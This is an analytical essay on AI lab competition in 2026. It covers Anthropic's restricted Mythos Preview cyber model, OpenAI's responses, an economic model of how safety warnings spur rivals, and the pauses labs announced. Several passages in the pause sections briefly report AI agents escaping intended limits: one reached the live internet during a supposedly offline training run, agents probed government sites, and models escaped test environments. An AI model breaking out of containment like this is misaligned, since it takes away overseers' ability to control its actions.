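On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It didn't plan to release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners included Apple, Microsoft and Google, which is one of Anthropic's main rivals.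 Anthropic offered the whole group up to $100 million in usage credits to look for flaws in their own systems.

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else and did not publish the details of most of the flaws the model had found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws still had no patch, so describing them would have helped attackers. For some of the unpatched flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the finding in April.

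However, Anthropic disclosed a great deal about the model's strength. It published a 244-page system card, a longer kind of model card, for a model it wasn't releasing (University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*). Carlini and colleagues compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. When given known flaws in Firefox, Opus had written working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. They also described how they put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code, asked it to find a vulnerability, and pointed each copy at a different file.

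Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the model to hack, and that the ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. That may have been the most useful statement for a rival, because a manager at OpenAI who believed it had good reason to think Claude had improved at many things besides hacking.

Defenders also benefited. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations. But as of April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Anthropic had found.

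### Was it marketing?

On a podcast two weeks after the announcement, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" (Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*). He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a bomb shelter for $100 million (Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). That figure is misleading because Anthropic was giving away $100 million in credits, although partners would have to pay once the credits ran out.

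Altman had an obvious interest in playing down Anthropic's model because he runs the company's closest competitor. But outsiders could check whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI then reviewed all the public evidence it could find, and treated discovering a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

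The evidence on exploitation supports Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on April 23, about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some people had thought the two models were equal. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview than the one partners received, and that both models scored close to the maximum on several tests.

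The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

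Anthropic warned of a real danger, though it might have overstated one part of it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that the model's skill at exploitation was one of the main reasons for restricting it. The evidence best supports this part of the warning, but the April announcement gave at least as much prominence to the thousands of flaws the model had found.

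An accurate warning can also be good marketing. Anthropic may have sincerely wanted to protect software and also been pleased that people now knew how good its model was. Whether it gained from the publicity matters to whether the warning made the world safer.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's actions over the next month look like a response to Mythos Preview, until one adds what it had done before:

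| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 5 | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives vetted defenders more capable or less restricted models |
| Late March | Altman tells staff that OpenAI has finished the initial training of a model codenamed Spud |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| April 9 | Axios reports that OpenAI is finalising a restricted cybersecurity product |
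| April 14 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| April 23 | OpenAI releases Spud to the public as GPT-5.5 |
| May 7 | OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber |

Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's "answer to Claude Mythos". OpenAI released it a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, but OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents it as an expansion of the February programme. The model was a version of the existing GPT-5.4 with extra cybersecurity training and fewer refusals. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a product of this kind two days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios corrected the story, which had originally confused the product with Spud.

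Spud was well advanced before the warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* reports that Altman expected to have it in "a few weeks", and OpenAI released it about a month later. But competition was already a motive. Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model*, reported that OpenAI was closing its video app, Sora, which staff had complained was using scarce computing power as rivalry with Anthropic and Google grew. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI's executives had also called Anthropic's rise a "code red" and a "wake-up call", and had turned towards business customers as a result.

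OpenAI's beliefs may have changed before April 7. Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks by then, so people at OpenAI could have heard about it in March. OpenAI could therefore have been responding to the model even if it acted before the announcement, although the February programme was probably too early.

The economist Haotian Ding uses Mythos Preview as the opening example in a theory of safety warnings, but concludes that public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. For cases like this, Ding proposes comparing what the rival did with the schedule it already had, and separating a faster push for capability from wider access for defenders. GPT-5.4-Cyber only widened access, since giving an existing model to vetted defenders doesn't advance the frontier. GPT-5.5 might count as a faster push if OpenAI had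 planned a later launch, but Altman's "few weeks" suggests that it hadn't.

Defenders had little time in any case. GPT-5.5 was on sale 16 days after Anthropic's warning. In tests cited in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the general public (Nolan, 2026).

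### A rumour about mathematics

Better evidence of pursuit comes from September, though the pursuit began with a rumour rather than a safety warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered one of its seven Millennium Prizes for showing whether smooth motion under these equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit.

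OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company heard on September 1 that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. "Inspired by these rumors" and by the performance of a model it had been training since August 28, OpenAI set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. At one point about 10,000 copies of the model were working together on Navier–Stokes. On September 5, about 88 hours after the first copies started, they had a proof that the fluid's motion can break down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof in a form that a computer could check.

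The rumour was wrong. It came from work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee. They had solved a different problem, about fluids without viscosity. This was a major result, but it did not solve a Millennium problem. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

This case comes closer than the Mythos case to showing what a belief can do by itself. The rival result that OpenAI thought it had heard about didn't exist, and OpenAI has said in writing that the rumour influenced it. OpenAI redirected a great deal of computing power within days, without needing a new product or lost customers to prompt it.

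There are still reasons for caution. OpenAI gives its new model's performance as a second motive, and it would surely have tried that model on hard mathematics sooner or later. It also doesn't say whether it thought a rival lab was responsible. In Buckmaster's account, reported by Scientific American, OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem. He alleges that it switched to his and Alpöge's method after hearing about their work. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof, and told Scientific American that the company hadn't used their prompts or proofs. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the dispute has made researchers wonder whether they can safely use a lab's tools for unpublished work.

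OpenAI was also using a model it had already built, and it says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place. The episode is therefore evidence that a rumour can redirect research, but not that it can make a lab cut safety work. When OpenAI announced the proof on September 8, it said the model was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which it had launched five days earlier. It said it was sharing this to inform the world about the pace of AI, but the announcement also gave rivals stronger evidence than a rumour to respond to.

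### Holding back as a signal

Labs were combining warnings with delays long before Mythos Preview. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2, said it was too dangerous to release in full, and released it in stages over the rest of the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, publicly argued for this approach, and Amodei led the team that built the model. Both men later helped found Anthropic.

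A lab that withholds a model gives up sales, which makes its warning easier to believe. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this kind of act a costly signal, meaning a statement or action that will cost the sender something if it doesn't follow through. The price may be political, reputational or financial. CSET lists four ways to create such costs:

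- Tying hands: making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs: paying from the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- Installment costs: agreeing to keep paying in the future, as with continuing checks on how a data centre uses its chips.
- Reducible costs: paying at the start but recovering some of the money later, depending on what the sender does.

CSET's brief treats Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 as an installment cost. Anthropic kept losing potential users for as long as it waited, so the delay was evidence that it wanted to avoid a rush. But the delay could only reassure rivals that knew about it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have known when it hurried out ChatGPT. If Anthropic had announced in the summer of 2022 that it had a chatbot and wouldn't release it that year, OpenAI might have felt less rushed in November, or it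 might have started work on ChatGPT sooner.

Mythos Preview was a clearer signal, because Anthropic announced both the model and the restriction. The company gave up general sales and promised to report publicly on the project within 90 days. But the publicity may have offset some of the lost revenue, and giving up sales persuaded rivals that the model's capabilities were real as well as persuading defenders of the danger.

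### Ding's model of a warning

Ding's mathematical model examines what a rival infers from a warning alone. Lab A has tested an AI model, and Lab B is its rival. A knows whether it has found a hazard, whether its research is advanced, and how much it would cost to verify and publish the finding. A can warn only if it has real evidence, so false alarms are impossible. B sees whether A issues a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

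Speeding up is worth more to B if A is advanced, because there is a market B could lose and still has time to win. A confirmed hazard makes speeding up less attractive, because both labs would suffer in an accident:

B's gain from speeding up after a warning = v − c − h

Here v is the commercial value of moving early, c is the ordinary cost of hurrying and h is the extra expected harm from rushing into a known hazard. Let v be 10 if A is advanced and 0 if it isn't, with c at 3 and h at 2. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is advanced, it expects to gain 5 and lose 5. So B speeds up if it thinks the probability is above 0.5. Ding calls this cutoff u, the pursuit threshold. Without the hazard it would be 0.3, so news of the danger by itself discourages B from speeding up, and a warning encourages B only through its news of A's progress.

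Suppose that 60% of the labs that find a hazard are advanced (q = 0.6). If every lab had to publish every hazard, B's belief after a warning would be 0.6, and it would always speed up. But labs choose whether to warn, and A's payoff from doing so is:

A's gain from warning = b − k − K × (chance that B speeds up)

The reward, b, includes A's benefit when defenders fix the problem, plus any praise or payment. The cost of reporting, k, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10. If B speeds up, A loses K, which is 2 for an advanced lab and 1 for any other, because an advanced lab's lead is more valuable.

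Suppose the reward is 2. If B always sped up after a warning, an advanced lab would gain at most 2 − 2 = 0 and would keep quiet. Only less advanced labs would warn, and B would have no reason to chase them. If B never sped up, both types would warn equally often, B's belief that the lab is advanced would be 0.6, and B would want to speed up. In equilibrium, B speeds up after half of all warnings, so advanced labs warn if their cost is below 1, which happens 10% of the time, and other labs warn if it is below 1.5, which happens 15% of the time. Of every 100 hazards, each type reports six. B's belief is then exactly 0.5, so it is indifferent between speeding up and waiting.

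Ding gives a formula for the reward at which B always speeds up:

full-pursuit reward = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

K_H is the loss of 2 and K_L is the loss of 1. With these numbers, the formula gives 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4. For rewards below 4, the chance of pursuit after a warning is the reward divided by 4.

If a government raises the reward from 2 to 3, labs report 18% of hazards instead of 12%. The chance of pursuit after each warning rises from 50% to 75%. B's belief stays at 0.5 because more frequent pursuit deters just enough advanced labs to cancel the effect of the larger reward. The share of hazards that lead to pursuit more than doubles, from 6% to 13.5%. An official who checked only whether the warnings were accurate, or whether advanced labs were sending a larger share of them, would miss this increase.

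That exact balance depends on B having a single threshold. Ding also works out a version in which rivals differ in how much they lose by hurrying. In that version, a higher reward raises the rival's belief a little but still leads to more warnings and more pursuit.

### Why advanced labs stay silent

In the example with a reward of 2, suppose a lab would have to spend 1.2 to check and publish its finding. The lab warns if its research is ordinary but stays silent if its research is advanced, even though the evidence of danger is the same. The public therefore hears warnings least often from the labs with the most valuable leads, and silence from a leading lab isn't much reassurance.

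If the reward is 1 or less, there is another equilibrium in which no lab warns, because every lab expects B to take a warning as proof of a breakthrough. Ding thinks this outcome is fragile because a less advanced lab loses less from pursuit and so has the most to gain by warning first. A rival that understands this wouldn't take the warning as a sign of a breakthrough.

Anthropic may be less reluctant to warn than the advanced labs in the model. In the model, a lab loses when rivals think it is ahead, whereas a real lab that seems ahead may gain customers, recruits and investors. These gains would add to the reward for warning, and they could be larger for the lab with the more impressive AI system.

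### When warnings make accidents less likely

Warnings reduce the risk of an accident if defenders' repairs help more than pursuit hurts:

change in risk = share of hazards reported × (chance of pursuit × harm from pursuit − benefit of repairs)

In Ding's own numerical example, repairs lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and pursuit raises it by 4. Combining these figures with the worked example above gives:

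| Reward for warning | Hazards reported | Chance of pursuit after a warning | Change in accident risk when there is a hazard (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.5% | 19% | −0.10 |
| 1.5 | 9% | 38% | −0.14 |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | −0.12 |
| 3 | 18% | 75% | 0 |
| 4 | 24% | 100% | +0.24 |

A modest reward is best here. Once the reward exceeds 3, each additional warning comes with so much pursuit by rivals that the world would be safer if nobody warned.

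The lowest reward, 0.75, is what a lab would gain from the repairs alone if it would lose 25 in an accident. Ding proves that warnings always lower the risk when this is the only reward. The lab has to pay for the verification and accept that rivals may try to catch up, and its only benefit is a smaller chance of a shared accident. It will therefore issue a warning only if that makes an accident less likely overall, including any risk added by rivals trying to catch up.

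The proof fails if the lab has other reasons to warn, and Ding lists publicity as one of them. So Altman's charge matters even if everything Anthropic said about Mythos Preview was true. If Anthropic expected the announcement to bring in customers, its willingness to warn doesn't prove that the benefit to defenders outweighed the effect on rivals. It may well have, but someone would have to measure it. The proof also assumes that the lab suffers from the accidents that pursuit causes. A lab whose warning protects its own customers, while its rival's haste endangers other people, might warn even when warning raises the total risk.

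### What a confidential channel changes

A lab could instead report a hazard privately to defenders. If rivals never found out, they would have no reason to speed up, and advanced labs would have no extra reason to keep quiet. But a private report may reach fewer of the people who need it.

In Ding's more realistic case, labs can choose between a public warning and a confidential one. If the reward is 3 for a public warning and 2.5 for a confidential one, because the confidential report leads to fewer repairs, labs that aren't advanced still go public and advanced labs divide between the two. The chance of pursuit after a public warning then falls from 75% to 25%, and labs report 26% of hazards instead of 18%. Even if a confidential report lowers the risk of an accident by only 1 percentage point instead of 3, total risk falls by about half a point when there is a hazard, whereas with public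 warnings alone it didn't fall at all.

B's belief after a public warning stays at 0.5 even after some advanced labs have switched to the private channel. If rivals stopped chasing, those labs would return to the public channel for the larger reward.

The choice of channel matters even more if reporting is compulsory. With the same numbers, if a law made labs publish every hazard, rivals would be certain to pursue, and the risk when there is a hazard would rise by 1 point. If the law instead made labs report every hazard in confidence, that risk would fall by 3 points, provided the reports reached as many defenders as publication would and nothing leaked.

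In practice, some information would probably leak. Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations, including Google, and a channel that excluded every company with its own AI models would also exclude many of the most important defenders. Leaks may also be less accurate than a public warning. In September, OpenAI acted on a rumour that two problems had been solved, when the actual solution was to a different, less famous one. A rival that hears only part of a confidential report could easily overestimate the lab that sent it, and the lab couldn't correct the mistake without making the report public.

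### If the lead can't be caught

All these results assume that B still has a chance of catching up. If B cannot catch up, news of A's progress discourages it, as happens with some laggards in patent races. The most advanced labs would then have the strongest reason to publicise their hazards. Ding cites models in which firms announce breakthroughs to persuade competitors to give up.

The events of 2026 better fit the case in which rivals can catch the leader, since OpenAI had a publicly available model with comparable skills within weeks of Anthropic's warning. This could change if a lab automated its own research and moved permanently ahead. How long rivals kept chasing it would depend on when they came to believe this had happened. A warning published shortly before then might make them try hardest, because they would think they had one last chance to catch up.

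## Whether labs that think they are ahead are readier to pause

A lab that thinks it has one last chance to catch up is unlikely to stop and test its models. The lab in front seems more likely to do so, since it can lose some time and still be first. But it may also have the most customers, the highest valuation and the most to lose.

### Time to spare, or something to lose

The idea that a lead gives a lab time to spare comes from the Armstrong model, in which a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. The opposite idea is that a lead makes a lab less willing to pause, because first place is valuable. A leader that pauses risks its revenue, its share price and, if it expects AI to take over AI research soon, its only chance of winning for good.

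Both ideas can be right, for leads of different sizes. Suppose a lab stops for six weeks while its rivals carry on at full speed:

| Position before the pause | Position after it | Does the lab lose first place? |
|---|---|---|
| Three months ahead | Six weeks ahead | No |
| One month ahead | Two weeks behind | Yes |
| One month behind | Two and a half months behind | It didn't have it |

A lab that is barely ahead has the strongest reason to refuse a pause, because it would lose first place. A lab that is already behind has no first place to protect, although it can still lose customers, and a lab far ahead can pause and keep its lead. Readiness to pause may therefore fall and then rise as a lab moves from behind to far ahead.

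A lab that is three months ahead but suspects its rival of hiding a much better model will think it has no lead, and will refuse a pause that it could easily take without falling behind.

### Written rules that depend on rivals

Three company documents make caution depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's 2018 Charter, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" another careful project that came close to building AGI first. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

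In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its safety requirements for dangerous capabilities. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions are that OpenAI first confirms that the danger in the world has really changed, announces the adjustment publicly, judges that it doesn't add much to the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

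Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In the original policy, the company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever anyone else was doing. Under the new policy, it would delay development if its leaders thought both that the company was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic blamed a political climate that valued national competitiveness over precaution, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz.

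| Rule | What sets it off | What the company then does | What the judgement depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A careful rival is about to reach AGI first | Stops competing and helps | The rival's unreleased work and its intentions |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May relax its own safeguards | A public model and partly hidden safeguards |
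| Anthropic's 2026 policy | Anthropic leads and the risk is serious | Delays development | Everyone's unreleased models |

Under the Charter, OpenAI is supposed to give way when it is behind, while Anthropic's policy is that Anthropic should slow down when it is ahead. These clauses would complement each other fairly well if both companies followed them and agreed about who led, but each company judges its own position and neither can see the other's best model. OpenAI could also avoid its clause indefinitely by deciding that Anthropic isn't careful enough to count as a "value-aligned" project, and it is still competing as of December 2026.

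The 2025 framework's condition is the easiest to check because it depends on a release. Outsiders can test a public model and often find out whether its safeguards work by trying to get around them. A false rumour about a rival shouldn't be enough to meet the condition.

Anthropic's clause is much more vulnerable to mistaken beliefs. In the first section's example, two labs each hide a model that beats the other's public one. If both had Anthropic's rule and judged by that comparison, both would think they were ahead and would delay. If each assumed the other was hiding something much better, neither would delay, even though the models and the danger were the same.

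Delays are expensive, so a manager who has to decide whether the company leads also has a motive to conclude that it doesn't. A company selling shares has a legal reason not to play down the competition, even though its salespeople will tell customers that it has the best model in the world.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the two leading labs called for slower development several times and stopped some of their work at least three times.

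| Date | Event | Trigger | Length and scope | Who seemed ahead | Rivals' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic asks for a way to pause together | AI's growing share of AI research | No work stopped | Anthropic, among private investors | OpenAI had said the day before that no one lab should set the pace |
| July 28 | More than 1,200 lab employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | The same worry, soon after the Hugging Face breach | No work stopped | Anthropic and OpenAI, both represented | Staff of Google and Meta signed too |
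| August 18 | OpenAI announces a pause | The breach | Two weeks, some reinforcement learning | Anthropic, narrowly | Anthropic saw no need to pause |
| Mid-September | Amodei proposes pacing | Faster progress and the breach | Outside evaluators, but no general slowdown | Disputed, as OpenAI had just claimed the lead | Altman agrees in principle |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses again | An AI agent reaches the internet | 11 days, most work on its top models | Nearly level | No matching pause reported |
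| October 26 | Anthropic publishes its prospectus | Its stock-market listing | Outside evaluators only | Anthropic, by one point | None reported |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a delay | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks, pretraining of one model | Anthropic, on most measures | OpenAI proposes limits but announces no delay |

### June and July: nobody wants to stop alone

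Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, wrote the June post. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but they didn't think Anthropic should go first. They argued that a pause by one lab would mainly change who led, without giving society the discussion it needed. A credible slowdown, they thought, would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. They expected labs to cheat, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead".

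This is what the second hypothesis predicts. Anthropic had just raised money at a $965 billion valuation, above OpenAI's last one, and had filed confidentially to go public that same week. It had a lead to lose and said that losing it would achieve little. But the argument doesn't quite show that a lone pause is useless, because the leader could stop for a month and still be ahead at the end. The argument is strongest against a long pause, or a pause by a lab that is barely ahead.

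The post was also a public statement of strength. Clark and Favaro said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. In Ding's model of safety warnings, rivals would be expected to react to those figures as well as to the proposal.

OpenAI had stated its view a day earlier, so it wasn't replying to Anthropic. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI thought decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group", and that democratic governments should make the rules. The companies differed about who should organise a slowdown, and neither offered to start one.

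By late July the labs' positions were closer together. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described a statement signed by Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, among others. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development, but they did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause.

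People signed the statement both at companies that were ahead and at Meta, which was well behind. This is evidence against the idea that only leaders want to slow down, but it is weak because signing didn't require the companies to give anything up.

The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. In a true prisoner's dilemma, trusting a rival to slow down wouldn't help, because a lab would still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that this may be too pessimistic. When the danger is high enough and labs can't hide their progress for long, each prefers to go slowly as long as the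 other does. In that case, labs mainly need a way to check on each other, which is close to what the signatories requested.

### OpenAI stops twice

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI became the first of the two leaders to stop important training. Altman said the breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) added in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* that it was also slowing the release of new models.

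The August pause covered only some reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI didn't obviously lose its position as a result. The company launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and by then was already training the model that would solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

OpenAI was therefore at a high point when it next talked about slowing down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) appeared the day after OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof. Two days later, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff and wanted to coordinate it with rival labs. Demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI had temporarily stopped selling new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company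 in that position loses less than usual by delaying a new model, because it can't serve all the customers it already has.

Amodei published his own proposal at about the same time. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up AI research across the industry since the summer, and he thought a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly as the ones at OpenAI could have caused a catastrophe. He said other companies should act as if the accident had happened to them. But the only step Amodei took alone was to admit embedded evaluators. The next step needed the other companies in democratic countries to take part, with government help where competition law got in the way, and the last needed other governments to take part. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman backed the idea and accepted that it would have a downside.

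On September 20, another OpenAI agent got onto the live internet during a training run that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company said it would resume after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was its second pause in three months.

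This pause was much broader than the one in August, but ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI even launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days after the incident. Along with the pause, it did hold back one commercial release. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was delayed because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, and OpenAI wasn't satisfied that it would stay within its instructions.

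OpenAI paused in August, when it seemed slightly behind, and again in September, when it seemed roughly level. Both times it paused because something had gone wrong, so neither hypothesis about the lead explains these pauses well. The accidents also threatened its business in a way that a pause didn't, since regulators and customers were watching. The Beijing newspaper's report says Anthropic had a smaller pause after its models escaped external test environments. Anthropic froze some of its reinforcement-learning environments, suspended training it considered non-essential and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability.

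OpenAI's rivals could have used those 11 days to get ahead. Anthropic's one-point lead in October probably had nothing to do with the pause, because Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 before OpenAI announced the pause. The pause or the cancelled release could still account for some of Anthropic's narrow lead in the autumn rankings.

Agreement in principle didn't lead to an actual deal. In October Altman described to his staff three ways of pacing that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to accept one of them.

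### The prospectus, and a delay five weeks later

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would accept the embedded evaluators on its own, but that any further measures had to cover the whole industry. The June post and the September essay were consistent with that reading. Investors who bought shares on November 19 had good reason to think that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its rivals did.

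Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided the next generation needed better alignment and better protection against theft than the company could provide at the time. The delay wasn't a response to an incident or a credible suspicion of one. If the work isn't good enough by January, the company will wait longer.

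*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, alongside the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any model that advances the frontier to help improve later ones. It is testing a rule that Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone, with a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

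Anthropic's pause is the strongest evidence that leaders have time to spare. It was the only one of the main pauses in 2026 that didn't follow an accident, and Anthropic had the top-ranked public model, an unreleased model that had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and $81 billion of new money. But Anthropic had also seemed to be ahead in June and October, when it was unwilling to slow down alone, so its rank can't explain why it changed its mind.

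Several other things had changed. METR had just reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) noted. The company had completed its public share sale, so it no longer had to worry about scaring off buyers. People it had once counted as allies were also criticising it. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed, and days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The elections had made stricter laws more likely, and a company that hopes to influence those laws benefits from showing that it can follow its own proposals.

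Anthropic's own policy makes being well ahead the condition for a delay, but Amodei didn't cite such a lead to justify the delay. He said that American labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". Either Anthropic's leaders privately thought the lead was big enough, or they were willing to delay without one.

### How much is six weeks?

Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for a race this close, and the public rankings give some idea of why. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about ten weeks later, scored about 62, a gain of roughly half a point a week. At that rate, OpenAI would need about six weeks to close Claude Fable 5.2's three-point lead, so Anthropic would give up its whole public lead if it really lost six weeks of progress.

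It probably lost far less. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive because of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Its median estimate was 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The number is small because Anthropic's research doesn't stop. Its staff can keep looking for better methods and keep training the models they already have, so the chips needn't sit idle. When pretraining starts in January, the staff can use what they learned in the meantime, and the new model may be better than the one they would have started in November.

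Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Customers and investors care when the next Claude model arrives, and a six-week delay to pretraining could postpone it by most of that time. Lifland's group cares when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on the total progress of research. A lab could therefore give up a noticeable amount of its perceived lead while hardly slowing progress toward dangerous AI. A lab that wanted credit for caution while losing as little technical progress as possible might choose this kind of delay, but a lab that needed time to secure its next model would choose it too.

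The group expects more from the waiting periods. Its median estimates, which are very uncertain, are as follows:

| Waiting period before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period repeats with every new model, while the pretraining delay happens once. It also withholds the new model, which is increasingly the best researcher available. The comparison is a little unfair to the pretraining delay, because the group assumed that the waiting periods would continue for as long as AI is speeding up its own development, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

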